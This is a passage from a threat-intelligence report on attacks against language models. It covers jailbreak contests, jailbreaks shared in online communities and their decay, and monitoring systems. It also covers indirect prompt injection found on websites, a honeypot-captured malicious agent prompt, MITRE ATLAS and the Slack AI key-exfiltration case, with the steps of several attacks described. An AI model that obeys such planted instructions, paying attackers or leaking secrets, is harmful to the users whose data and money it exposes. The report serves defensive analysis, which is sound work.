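Real attempts are not independent, however. Participants learn from failures and copy what works, which helps a persistent attacker. Some tasks are also much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 24 of the scenarios had no successful attack. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect only about seven such scenarios. The formula therefore overestimates the risk for a product whose tasks resemble those 24 scenarios and underestimates it for one whose tasks resemble the other 13.

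The first contest's organisers measured the effect of repeated attempts more directly by replaying 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the experiment represents an attacker with a set of proven methods, and a beginner would probably need many more tries.

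In other respects, the second contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to their planted text and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger who emails a company's assistant knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They also point out that an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day, so even a low rate matters. A team estimating its own risk needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices, which the contests did not measure.

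### Commercial interests

Many product demonstrations come from companies that sell protection. Miggo offers a platform for detecting and responding to attacks on applications (Dataconomy, 2026), and Novee builds AI agents for automated security testing. PromptArmor, which counted changes to connectors, sells monitoring of those connectors. One exception is a series of demonstrations that a single researcher, Johann Rehberger, published in August 2025. Willison lists them in *The Summer of Johann*, including one against GitHub Copilot.

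A commercial interest influences which findings appear and how serious they sound, though it doesn't make them false. A security company gains little by announcing that it failed to break a product, so readers can't calculate a success rate from published demonstrations. The company may also assign the severity score itself, as Manifold did when it gave the Claude for Chrome flaw 7.7 out of 10, or 9.6 for users who let Claude act without asking.

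Competitions have interested parties too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the second contest, and their own models were among the targets. Gray Swan makes an automated attack tool that developers have used to evaluate models. Hiding the models' names gave participants less opportunity for favouritism, but it could not correct any bias in the choice of scenarios. Prizes also affect what participants look for. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave participants a reason to shorten attacks that already worked.

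### What makes a demonstration credible

The best evidence is a set of steps that someone else can repeat. The Hacker News unpacked the version of Claude for Chrome that was current in July 2026 and found that it still contained the code that accepted faked clicks. As of 14 July, Anthropic had issued neither a patch nor an advisory (a public notice describing a flaw and its remedy). The independent check makes Manifold's finding credible even without either.

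Reproducing an attack on a model is harder because the same input can give different results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. One failed attempt therefore proves little, and a good report includes the number of attempts and the success rate.

Confirmation from the developer is also strong evidence, since the developer can inspect the system from the inside and has no wish to exaggerate the problem. Press coverage is weaker evidence. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and the other news stories about the calendar flaw repeat Miggo's account, so an analyst should count them as one source and Google's confirmation as a second.

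An advisory is better still, because it commits the developer to details. Amazon's notice about the forged tool requests gives the flaw an entry in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, names the affected service and states that the fault existed before 31 July 2026. An analyst can use these details to work out whether a particular system was exposed.

Even a well-documented demonstration doesn't show how many criminals know the method or whether anyone used it before the fix. A fix also may not cover every product with the same weakness. Amazon repaired its hosted service, but The Hacker News found on 5 August that a similar shortcut was still in Strands, the open-source code that the researchers say the service is built on. Companies that run Strands themselves may be exposed if outsiders can insert structured messages into the agent's conversation, so they need to check their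 own installations.

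## Watching the online communities where attack prompts are shared

People who jailbreak models as a hobby often post an attack as soon as it works, whereas security companies choose when to publish and academics usually wait until a study is finished. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, such posts appeared within hours whenever a big company released a new model.

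Almost anyone can take part, because the attacks use ordinary language and users can see at once in the chat window whether one has worked. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. People without technical training also succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to do better.

Techniques can appear in forums, chat servers and code repositories before they appear in papers. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a jailbreak that tells ChatGPT to play a character who ignores the rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest version in their collection to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. When they first released their study that August, people had been sharing variants for seven months.

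Some techniques appear in papers first, as indirect injection and the gradient search of Zou and colleagues did. Online communities are most likely to be ahead of papers on jailbreaks that one person can write by hand and test.

### Who shares attacks, and why

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

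Most attacked models for fun or out of curiosity. Many also worried about the technology and wanted to show that its developers could not control it. Some did it as part of their job or hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the attention that a good post brings.

The interviewees constantly borrowed and reworked each other's prompts. One thought the active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most, so an analyst could have followed much of the activity through a few accounts. Even professional red teamers built their first collections of methods from Twitter. However, most interviewees kept no organised record of their attempts, and much of their knowledge circulated as screenshots, which may not show which version of the model the person attacked or how many attempts failed first.

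None of the interviewees said they wanted to cause harm. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes, and they studied only those who shared their methods openly. The interviews help explain why hobbyists publish attacks, but they reveal little about people who keep them secret.

### How monitoring works

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks online communities every hour. It covers three Reddit forums, public Discord servers, GitHub, Twitter and specialist security forums.

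A keyword filter then removes most of the unrelated posts. PrompTrend uses a list of 127 terms, designed to grow as new slang appears. Broad terms let in many irrelevant posts, while narrow ones miss techniques that nobody has named yet. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched cybercrime forums for words such as "prompt" and "model" to find out how criminals use AI. After discarding threads from before November 2022, they still had 97,895.

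Next, a language model judges whether each remaining post is relevant. The model that Hughes and colleagues used kept 2,603 threads, and when they read these, about one in five had nothing to do with the subject. The selection was also misleading, because they had asked the model for discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking, and it left out other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums. A model could miss a new attack technique in the same way, because the technique may not fit any description the analysts have provided. Hughes and colleagues also read random samples, and a security team could read a random sample of the posts its filter rejects.

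PrompTrend then removes duplicates. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two prompts as the same if their similarity score reaches 0.85 (identical texts score 1). Shen and colleagues instead compared prompts letter by letter and grouped similar ones without deleting any. Grouping seems safer here, since a small change in wording may get a prompt past a filter.

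Finally, analysts try the remaining prompts on real models. Without this step they know only that someone claimed an attack worked.

### How long shared prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks, mostly identified by users' own labels. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, almost four in five did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting and improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

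Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, and its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case developers noticed. From September 2023, about three quarters of the jailbreaks appeared on the websites, so an analyst still using a list of sources chosen that spring would have missed most of them.

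The researchers tested how long the prompts kept working by combining them with questions that OpenAI's rules forbade and trying them on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | 11 largest families: average | 11 largest families: best prompt | Smaller families: average | Smaller families: best prompt |
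|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The first column is high because the questions included requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. The averages therefore overstate the jailbreaks' effect.

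By November, the model was less likely to answer a question accompanied by a typical jailbreak than the same question alone. It refused to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that detected these prompts. The safeguard was easy to evade. Typing errors in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

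The prompts lost most of their effect between the June and November versions, and we cannot date the change more precisely from three tests. Shen and colleagues also report that one highly effective prompt had been online for over 240 days, but nobody tested whether it kept working throughout that time.

Jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, possibly because attackers had to work harder. However, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found that jailbreak attempts in a collection of 2.2 million conversations were barely more complex than ordinary chats, by measures such as variety of vocabulary, and did not become more complex over time. This is weak evidence about the prompts that communities share, because the study counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's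 messages as toxic. That method could include insults and would miss politely worded jailbreaks.

### What PrompTrend measured

Gasmi and colleagues ran PrompTrend from January to May 2025 and ended up with 198 distinct items, 43% of them from Discord. They report that the filters reduced 2.1 million posts a day to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with 198 items in five months.

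They tested the items on nine commercial models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Before each test, a program altered the prompt in one of 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal. Clearly harmful content appeared in 2.0% of the tests, and the rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% of the tests produced ambiguous or partly compliant answers, so counting some of these as failures could change the results considerably.

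Emotional appeals worked in 4.9% of tests and a common text encoding in 2.7%. The researchers added these alterations themselves, so the comparison does not show how well the original posts worked or which methods the communities preferred.

The number of tests is also puzzling. Testing 198 items with 71 alterations on nine models should produce about 126,500 tests, but the researchers report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries. That total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 items before removing duplicates. If they tested all 312, reposted prompts counted more than once.

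PrompTrend also scores each item from 0 to 100. The full design uses six features: potential harm, technical sophistication, popularity in the community, success across different models, survival after developers' fixes, and speed of spread. This study used only the first three, weighted equally. Of these, only popularity, measured by user engagement with the post, was a social feature.

The researchers report that the score separated low-risk items (0 to 33) from moderate-risk ones (34 to 66) with 78% accuracy. No item scored above 47. Attacks in the moderate group succeeded somewhat more often, 16.9% of the time compared with 11.3% in the low group. Both rates are well above the overall rate of 2.0%, probably because an attack counted as a success here if it worked on any of the nine models.

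A more informative result is that the score would rank a successful attack above a failed one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the 72% figure may be optimistic, because the researchers moved the boundaries between the risk groups after seeing the results. Items scoring 42 to 47 had succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41, and the new boundaries put them in the same group. The score needs a test on new data before a security team relies on it.

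Only 12 of the 71 alterations (16.9%) worked across companies, meaning they succeeded in more than 2% of tests on more than one family of models. This is a share of alterations, not of prompts, although Gasmi and colleagues later describe it as the share of attacks that transfer. Dziemian and colleagues found much higher transfer rates, but they replayed only attacks that had already beaten a model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

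### Whether PrompTrend shows early detection

Gasmi and colleagues argue that communities refine attacks weeks or months before formal assessments include them, and that the PrompTrend system can catch them early. That may be true, but their data cannot show it because they do not compare when PrompTrend found a technique with when the first paper or developer's warning about it appeared.

Their evidence about change over time is also weak. They call the collection the first longitudinal dataset of its kind, meaning one that follows the same items over time, but later describe it as a snapshot. They planned to retest items after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days but left this for future work. Their example of a jailbreak spreading from one platform to another is hypothetical. They found that newer Claude models failed more often than older ones, but this compares different models and does not show whether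 the attacks changed.

The dated posts that Shen and colleagues collected are better evidence. They show that someone watching Reddit and Discord in 2023 would have seen a jailbreak an average of about three weeks before it reached the websites. To show that monitoring gives defenders a head start, researchers would need to run a system for a year or so, record the date of every alert, and compare those dates with developers' first warnings. They would also need to count the false alarms and the techniques the system missed.

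### What monitoring misses and exaggerates

Analysts can't see what people share in private. People interviewed by Inie and colleagues mentioned an invitation-only Slack group for professional red teamers, and PrompTrend covered only public forums in English. Gasmi and colleagues suggest that PrompTrend found no high-risk items because people keep the most serious attacks to themselves. That is plausible, but PrompTrend would also have found none if its score underrates serious attacks.

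Public communities also focus on attacks that people can try in their own chat window. Someone who wants to plant instructions in a company's incoming mail has little reason to post the method on Reddit, so the company with the email assistant would learn more about that threat from demonstrations on similar products.

How widely a jailbreak prompt is shared is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so a team that tests only the most popular prompts can miss effective ones. Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5. In November, three prompts from these families still succeeded over 80% of the time, while the best of the popular prompts had fallen below 50%.

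Sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues found many advertisements for "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for criminals without the usual restrictions, and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether these products were useful. They also cite an earlier study in which 212 such services depended on only eight underlying systems. An analyst who counted advertisements would have greatly overestimated the threat. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have a similar incentive to exaggerate.

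### Consent and privacy

Analysts collect people's posts without their consent. Researchers usually reply that the posts are public. Shen and colleagues' institutional ethics board did not consider their work human-subjects research, and Gasmi and colleagues received an exemption on similar grounds. The argument is weaker for an invitation-only Discord server, especially if its members have asked each other to keep the prompts private.

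Hughes and colleagues sought ethical approval. They followed the British Society of Criminology's guidelines, which allow researchers to study public online communities without individual consent, particularly if they study collective patterns rather than individuals. They did not name the forums or try to identify anyone, and they ran their language model on their own computers so that no posts went to an outside company.

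This justification fits threat intelligence less well, because following individuals can be most useful there. A team looking for early warnings would want to watch the 28 persistent accounts, not the hundreds that posted once. It could replace usernames with codes, as Gasmi and colleagues did, and still recognise the same person's posts. But anyone with the exact wording of a post may be able to find its author with a search engine. Hughes and colleagues altered their quotations for ethical reasons, but a reworded jailbreak may not work the same way, so a security team has to keep the original text and limit who can read it.

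## Attacks found in the wild, and how long after the first warning

Forum posts show which attacks people discuss, but analysts need records of actual attacks to learn which ones attackers use on real targets. They can scan the public web for planted instructions, study data from security companies' customers, set up decoy systems, or read what AI developers publish about abuse of their models.

### Scanning the public web

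In 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Google first used software to find well-known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases.

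Google sorted most of the remaining texts into six groups. Some were pranks, such as a request that assistants change their tone. Others gave assistants helpful context for a summary, promoted a business, or tried to keep AI systems away. One site trying to keep them away sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

The two malicious groups aimed at stealing data and destroying files. Google found only a few attempts at theft, and little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. The destructive texts came mostly from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google thought the texts were unlikely to work.

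Google reports that malicious texts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it corrected for this.

Anyone can repeat such a scan, and it covers sites that no security company's customer has visited. But it misses most social media, pages behind a login, private email and any attack with unusual wording. It also finds only the planted text, so it can't show whether an AI system ever read or obeyed it.

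Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Google's results alongside those of Forcepoint, a security company that searched public websites for similar texts. Forcepoint found complete instructions for a PayPal payment, a text that steered agents to a donation page, and a widely distributed text that may have been a test of which systems were vulnerable. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying each other's prompts would produce the same pattern.

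### Data from customers' systems

A 2026 study by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, used telemetry (data that security products send back to their makers) to examine indirect injection on websites. It describes 12 cases in detail and 22 techniques for writing or hiding the injected instructions. The table gives the attacks' most common aims.

| Aim | Share of detections | Example |
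|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant produce irrelevant text | 28.6% | A request to print "cabbage" five million times, rated separately as a minor waste of resources, is similar in spirit |
| Destroy data | 14.2% | A command to delete a database |
| Get past content moderation | 9.5% | A scam advertisement that claims to be approved already |
| Stop AI systems from processing the page | about 8% | Text that deliberately sets off safety filters |
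| Promote a site in AI recommendations | about 8% | A fake copy of a betting site that calls itself the only trusted source |
| Trigger a payment | about 6% | A request to send $5,000 to a PayPal account |

Unit 42 does not state the total number of detections, so these percentages show the mix of aims but not the scale of the problem.

Unit 42 also rates severity by what an instruction would do if a system obeyed it, so the command to delete a database is "critical" even though it is a single line hidden in a page's code. Google looked at similar texts and mostly saw pranks and experiments. Unit 42 rated eight of its 12 cases high or critical, but an analyst can't assume from those ratings that serious criminals wrote them.

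Unit 42 first reported the clearest malicious case in December 2025. A web page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The page contained 24 versions of this instruction, concealed in different ways, so a filter that caught most of them could still let one through. The page's author plainly wanted to deceive people for money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in real use.

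Most of the techniques were simple. In 85.2% of detections, the text relied on social engineering, such as a claim of authority or a pretended security update, and 37.8% of the instructions were plainly visible on the page. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that attackers choose low-effort methods when these are good enough.

Telemetry can reveal attacks that the public web does not, but it covers only the company's own customers and what its products are built to detect. Different companies may also count the same pages, so adding their totals could count one attacker twice. Unit 42 describes a hidden PayPal payment and a donation request in a page's metadata, and Forcepoint describes two payment cases that sound very similar.

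Some planted instructions come from ordinary businesses. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, published by the security company Intrinsec, reports that Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The atlas lists this as a real incident. The prompts manipulated users, but counting the 31 companies as criminals would be misleading.

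### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a vulnerable system and records what attackers do to it. Since it has no legitimate users, almost everything that reaches it is suspicious.

In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen access keys or searching for configuration files, so the total does not measure attacks on a model's behaviour.

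One group of attackers sent the decoy its entire working prompt, apparently believing that a real model would carry it out. The prompt told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It came with about 74 tool definitions.

The prompt also contained a jailbreak. One part described reading secret keys as normal programming work, and another cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator and treated any refusal as betrayal. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script that would have installed mining software.

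A honeypot can therefore capture the full text and date of an attack that a victim may never find or publish. Symantec's decoy could not show whether the jailbreak would have worked on a real model. It was also poorly suited to observing indirect injection, which requires an assistant that reads other people's content. The company with the email assistant could set up a decoy mailbox with an assistant attached, but an attacker targeting a particular employee would never write to it.

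### Developers' abuse reports

AI developers can examine the requests people send to their models and the accounts that send them. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines observations from Gemini with the group's own research and break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The February edition covers the last quarter of 2025.

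These reports mainly cover criminals and spies who use AI to attack other people, with less on attacks against AI systems themselves. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the September findings, which include theft of access to paid AI services and attempts to obtain companies' proprietary AI assets.

A developer also loses sight of attackers who move to another model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports on 16 criminal forums that the security company Bitsight followed from February to August 2026. Skilled members increasingly discussed models they could download and run on rented servers, where no provider checks requests or closes accounts. Others used stolen API keys, so their requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. A drop in the jailbreaks a developer records in a month may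 therefore mean that its safeguards improved or that its most capable abusers left.

### Criminal tools for sale

In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools for indirect injection sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions that a person is unlikely to notice. One tool writes white text on a white background. Another hides a request for spreadsheets inside a PDF that looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The scanning service VirusTotal found nothing wrong with the file.

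Proofpoint saw examples of what the tools produce, which is better evidence than an advertisement alone. It called the methods experimental and doubted that an agent would read the text in that PDF as its author intended. It had seen attackers prepare these methods far more often than use them. Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits commercially from concern about the threat, but here it plays down how advanced the threat is. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) repeats these findings and adds no independent evidence of attacks.

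On 12 August 2026, the security company Trellix released a report on products that use AI for crime, most of which do not attack anybody's model. *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？*, @IT's Japanese account of the report, lists tools that plan break-ins or disguise malware, and chatbots without restrictions. Trellix could not confirm that the planning tool works as advertised.

Bitsight found that forum mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by a combined 67%. That figure may include questions about how to install an agent, so the rise in interest in injection could be much smaller or larger. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic.

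### Whether any of the attacks succeeded

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in early July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site, described in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, offered a Python library and asked human visitors to pay for a developer key. Off-screen text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most.

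Payments in ether are public, so Zscaler could check the attacker's wallet. It had received money, but never in the amount the site requested, and the payments could have come from other sources. Few other injections leave a trace that outsiders can check. If an assistant had quietly forwarded a document, for example, the only record might be in the victim's logs.

Zscaler also gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool in an isolated test and ran it on 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack could therefore work on someone whose agent has both tools and permission to spend, but the test does not show how many such people visited the site.

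Google, Unit 42, Zscaler and Proofpoint all found malicious text or tools, but none confirmed a victim of indirect injection. They mostly looked at what attackers had prepared. Successful attacks would be easier to find by investigating a company that had lost data, though even there the cause may be hard to establish. Intrinsec notes that many losses involving AI features begin with ordinary phishing or a stolen account, which gives the attacker an assistant with too much access.

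### From the first paper to criminal use

The table counts calendar months from the first version of the paper by Greshake and colleagues. The dates are publication dates, so each event may have happened earlier.

| Event | Date | Months since the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | 0 |
| Their revised paper includes attacks on Bing Chat, a real product | May 2023 | 3 |
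| Unit 42 reports the scam advertisement with hidden instructions | December 2025 | 34 |
| Microsoft reports the prompts from 31 companies | February 2026 | 36 |
| Reports appear of hidden payment requests (Zscaler) and injection tools for sale (Proofpoint) | July 2026 | 41 |

The step from paper to product took at most three months, and documented criminal use followed 31 months later. The 31 months may be an overestimate, because the malware sample that McHugh describes, which contains text for AI analysis tools, may be older than the scam advertisement. Criminals also have no reason to announce their first attempt. These studies give no date for a confirmed theft through indirect injection.

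Next time, defenders should not expect nearly three years between the first warning and real attacks. Google suggests that attackers long saw injection as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Proofpoint speculates that criminals had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still worked so well. Both explanations depend on how useful and common AI agents are, which is changing quickly. In January 2026, Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini through calendar invitations. By July, six months later, Proofpoint had found a criminal tool that generates such invitations, although its seller may have had the idea independently.

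In May 2021, MITRE added an entry on reading a target's journal and conference papers to learn how its AI works. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 62 months later, still grades this technique as Feasible. MITRE began grading techniques only in 2025, so the entry had no grade for most of that time. An attacker who reads a published paper leaves no trace with the victim, so the entry could stay at Feasible however common the technique becomes.

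The earliest known post of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak is from January 2023, seven months before the study by Shen and colleagues. Other researchers may have described the jailbreak sooner, so the public was up to seven months ahead of researchers. Three years after the original prompts, Unit 42 found the same kind of persona in instructions planted on websites.

### What became of the 2023 predictions

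Greshake and colleagues predicted six kinds of harm from indirect injection. People have since attempted most of them.

| Predicted harm | Attempts found | Likely authors |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | A few web pages that ask for data; criminal tools for theft by email, PDF and calendar | Experimenters and criminal sellers |
| Fraud | The scam advertisement, the fake betting site and hidden payment requests | Mostly scammers |
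| Intrusion | Commands to delete files or databases; buttons that alter an assistant's memory | Pranksters, site owners and ordinary companies |
| Malware | No injection in these studies spread from one assistant to another | None identified |
| Manipulated content | Biased recommendations, reviews and hiring decisions | Businesses and job applicants |
| Availability | Endless pages, requests for enormous answers and a command meant to crash the computer | Site owners who want to keep AI systems out |

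This is a respectable forecast, but the six groups cover most of what anyone could want from a hijacked assistant, so some matches were likely. The paper also included no dates and no prediction of which harm would come first. Manipulated content has attracted an unusually wide range of people, perhaps because a business can promote itself this way without thinking of it as an attack.

Criminals are spreading malware by publishing malicious add-ons and waiting for someone to install them. This method may not need injection at all, and an analyst who watched only for the self-spreading email of 2023 would have missed it. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Members of the forums that Bitsight followed were studying a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent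 code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents.

### Why nobody can calculate the accuracy of early warnings

A security team that wanted to know how far to trust early warnings about new techniques would sort every technique by whether someone warned of it and whether attackers later used it.

| | Attackers used it | Attackers did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Hit. Analysts record examples, such as indirect prompt injection, but have no complete count. | False alarm. Nobody counts these, because an absence of reports does not prove an absence of attacks. |
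| **Nobody warned** | Miss. Analysts learn of some after an incident, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. | Correct silence. Nobody lists the techniques that no one described and no one used. |

The team would then divide the hits by all the warnings to find how often a warning comes true. Dividing the hits by all the techniques that attackers used would show how often a warning came first. The team would also need the bottom right cell to find how often harmless techniques set off a warning.

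Intrinsec's report lists 16 research cases and 20 real incidents under 12 threat scenarios. Six scenarios have both kinds of case, three have only research and three have only incidents. Counting these as hits, false alarms and misses respectively would mean that six of nine warnings came true (67%), and that warnings preceded six of the nine kinds of attack that happened (also 67%).

Neither figure means much. Intrinsec chose the most notable public reports, so a blank in its table doesn't mean that no incident occurred. For example, the table lists no real incident of direct injection or jailbreaking, although Symantec's honeypot captured a jailbreak from active criminals. Reclassifying that scenario as one with a real incident raises the first figure to 78% and the second to 70%. The table also doesn't record whether the research came before the incident, so it doesn't show whether the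 research could have served as a warning.

Even with better records, the team would have to decide how long to wait before calling a warning false. The 2023 paper on indirect injection would count as a false alarm with a two-year limit but as a correct warning with a three-year limit. The team would also have to decide whether to count that paper as one warning or six.

Some warnings fail to come true because people act on them. If a company reads about EchoLeak and stops its assistant from sending data to outsiders, attackers may never try the method there. The table would record a false alarm even though the warning had worked. To tell the two apart, the team would need to know what attackers would have done without the warning. It could partly estimate this by comparing companies that made the change with similar ones that did not, if both kept the logs and were willing to share them.

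## Open catalogues of attack techniques

Evidence about attacks is scattered across papers, product demonstrations, forum posts and customers' logs, and the same attack often has different names. An open catalogue gives each technique or event its own number and description, which anyone can look up for free. MITRE ATLAS does this for techniques against AI systems. Other catalogues record flaws, harmful events or new jailbreaks.

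### How ATLAS is organised

In October 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE renamed ATLAS the following year. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The early entries dealt mostly with attacks on classifiers, such as malware detectors. MITRE added entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks in October 2023.

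MITRE publishes the catalogue as a data file that people and programs can read. It contains four main kinds of record. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting data out of a system. A technique is a way of achieving it, and may have several sub-techniques. A mitigation is a countermeasure, and a case study lists the steps of a real attack or a test, with the technique used in each.

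Fourteen of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by practising on a copy.

### One technique: LLM Prompt Injection

The entry for prompt injection shows what a technique record contains.

| Field | Content in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number | AML.T0051 |
| Description | Malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions |
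| Platforms | Generative AI and agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Created | 25 October 2023 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |
| References | None |
| Sub-techniques | Direct (Realized), Indirect (Demonstrated), Triggered (Demonstrated) |

MITRE added "Triggered" in November 2025 for instructions that take effect when the user does something or an event occurs, such as an email arriving.

Throughout the file, a technique's grade is at least as high as that of its highest-graded sub-technique. The company with the email assistant could therefore easily misread this entry, because prompt injection as a whole is graded Realized, but indirect injection, the form that threatens the assistant most, is graded only Demonstrated.

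That lower grade looks out of date, given the scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. MITRE may want evidence that an AI system obeyed the hidden instructions, but success is not part of its definition of Realized. The entry's modification date is May 2026, but most entries in the file have the same date, probably from a bulk edit, so it doesn't show that anyone reconsidered the grade then.

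The entry has no references of its own, so readers have to look for the evidence in the case studies. The ATLAS website has shown examples from these case studies on its technique pages since October 2021, according to MITRE (2021).

### One case study: data taken from Slack AI

In August 2024 the company PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages the user is allowed to read, which include the user's private messages and everything in the workspace's public channels.

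The researchers posted instructions in a public channel. When another user asked Slack AI for a secret key stored in a private channel, it found both the key and the researchers' message. It then followed the instructions and showed the user a link with the key hidden in its address. If the user clicked the link, the key went to the researchers' server.

ATLAS lists this attack as case study AML.CS0035. Each case study gives the date, the people who carried out the attack, the target and the public sources, and classifies the event as either an exercise by researchers or an incident caused by real attackers. The main part is the procedure, which breaks the attack into steps. The table pairs the steps of the Slack attack with the ATLAS techniques whose definitions fit them.

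| What happened | ATLAS technique | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers wrote a message that Slack AI would find when someone asked about the key | Retrieval Content Crafting | Demonstrated |
| They posted it where Slack AI would search | RAG Poisoning (planting content in a store that a model searches before it answers) | Demonstrated |
| Slack AI read the message and followed its instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
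| Slack AI retrieved the key from the user's private channel | RAG Credential Harvesting | Demonstrated |
| The answer contained a link with the key in its address | LLM Response Rendering | Demonstrated |

The company with the email assistant doesn't use Slack AI, but it can check whether each step of the attack would work on its own product. For example, its assistant might also display links that it created by following instructions in a stranger's email. If the company removes such links or shows their full address, it interrupts the last step even when the earlier ones succeed.

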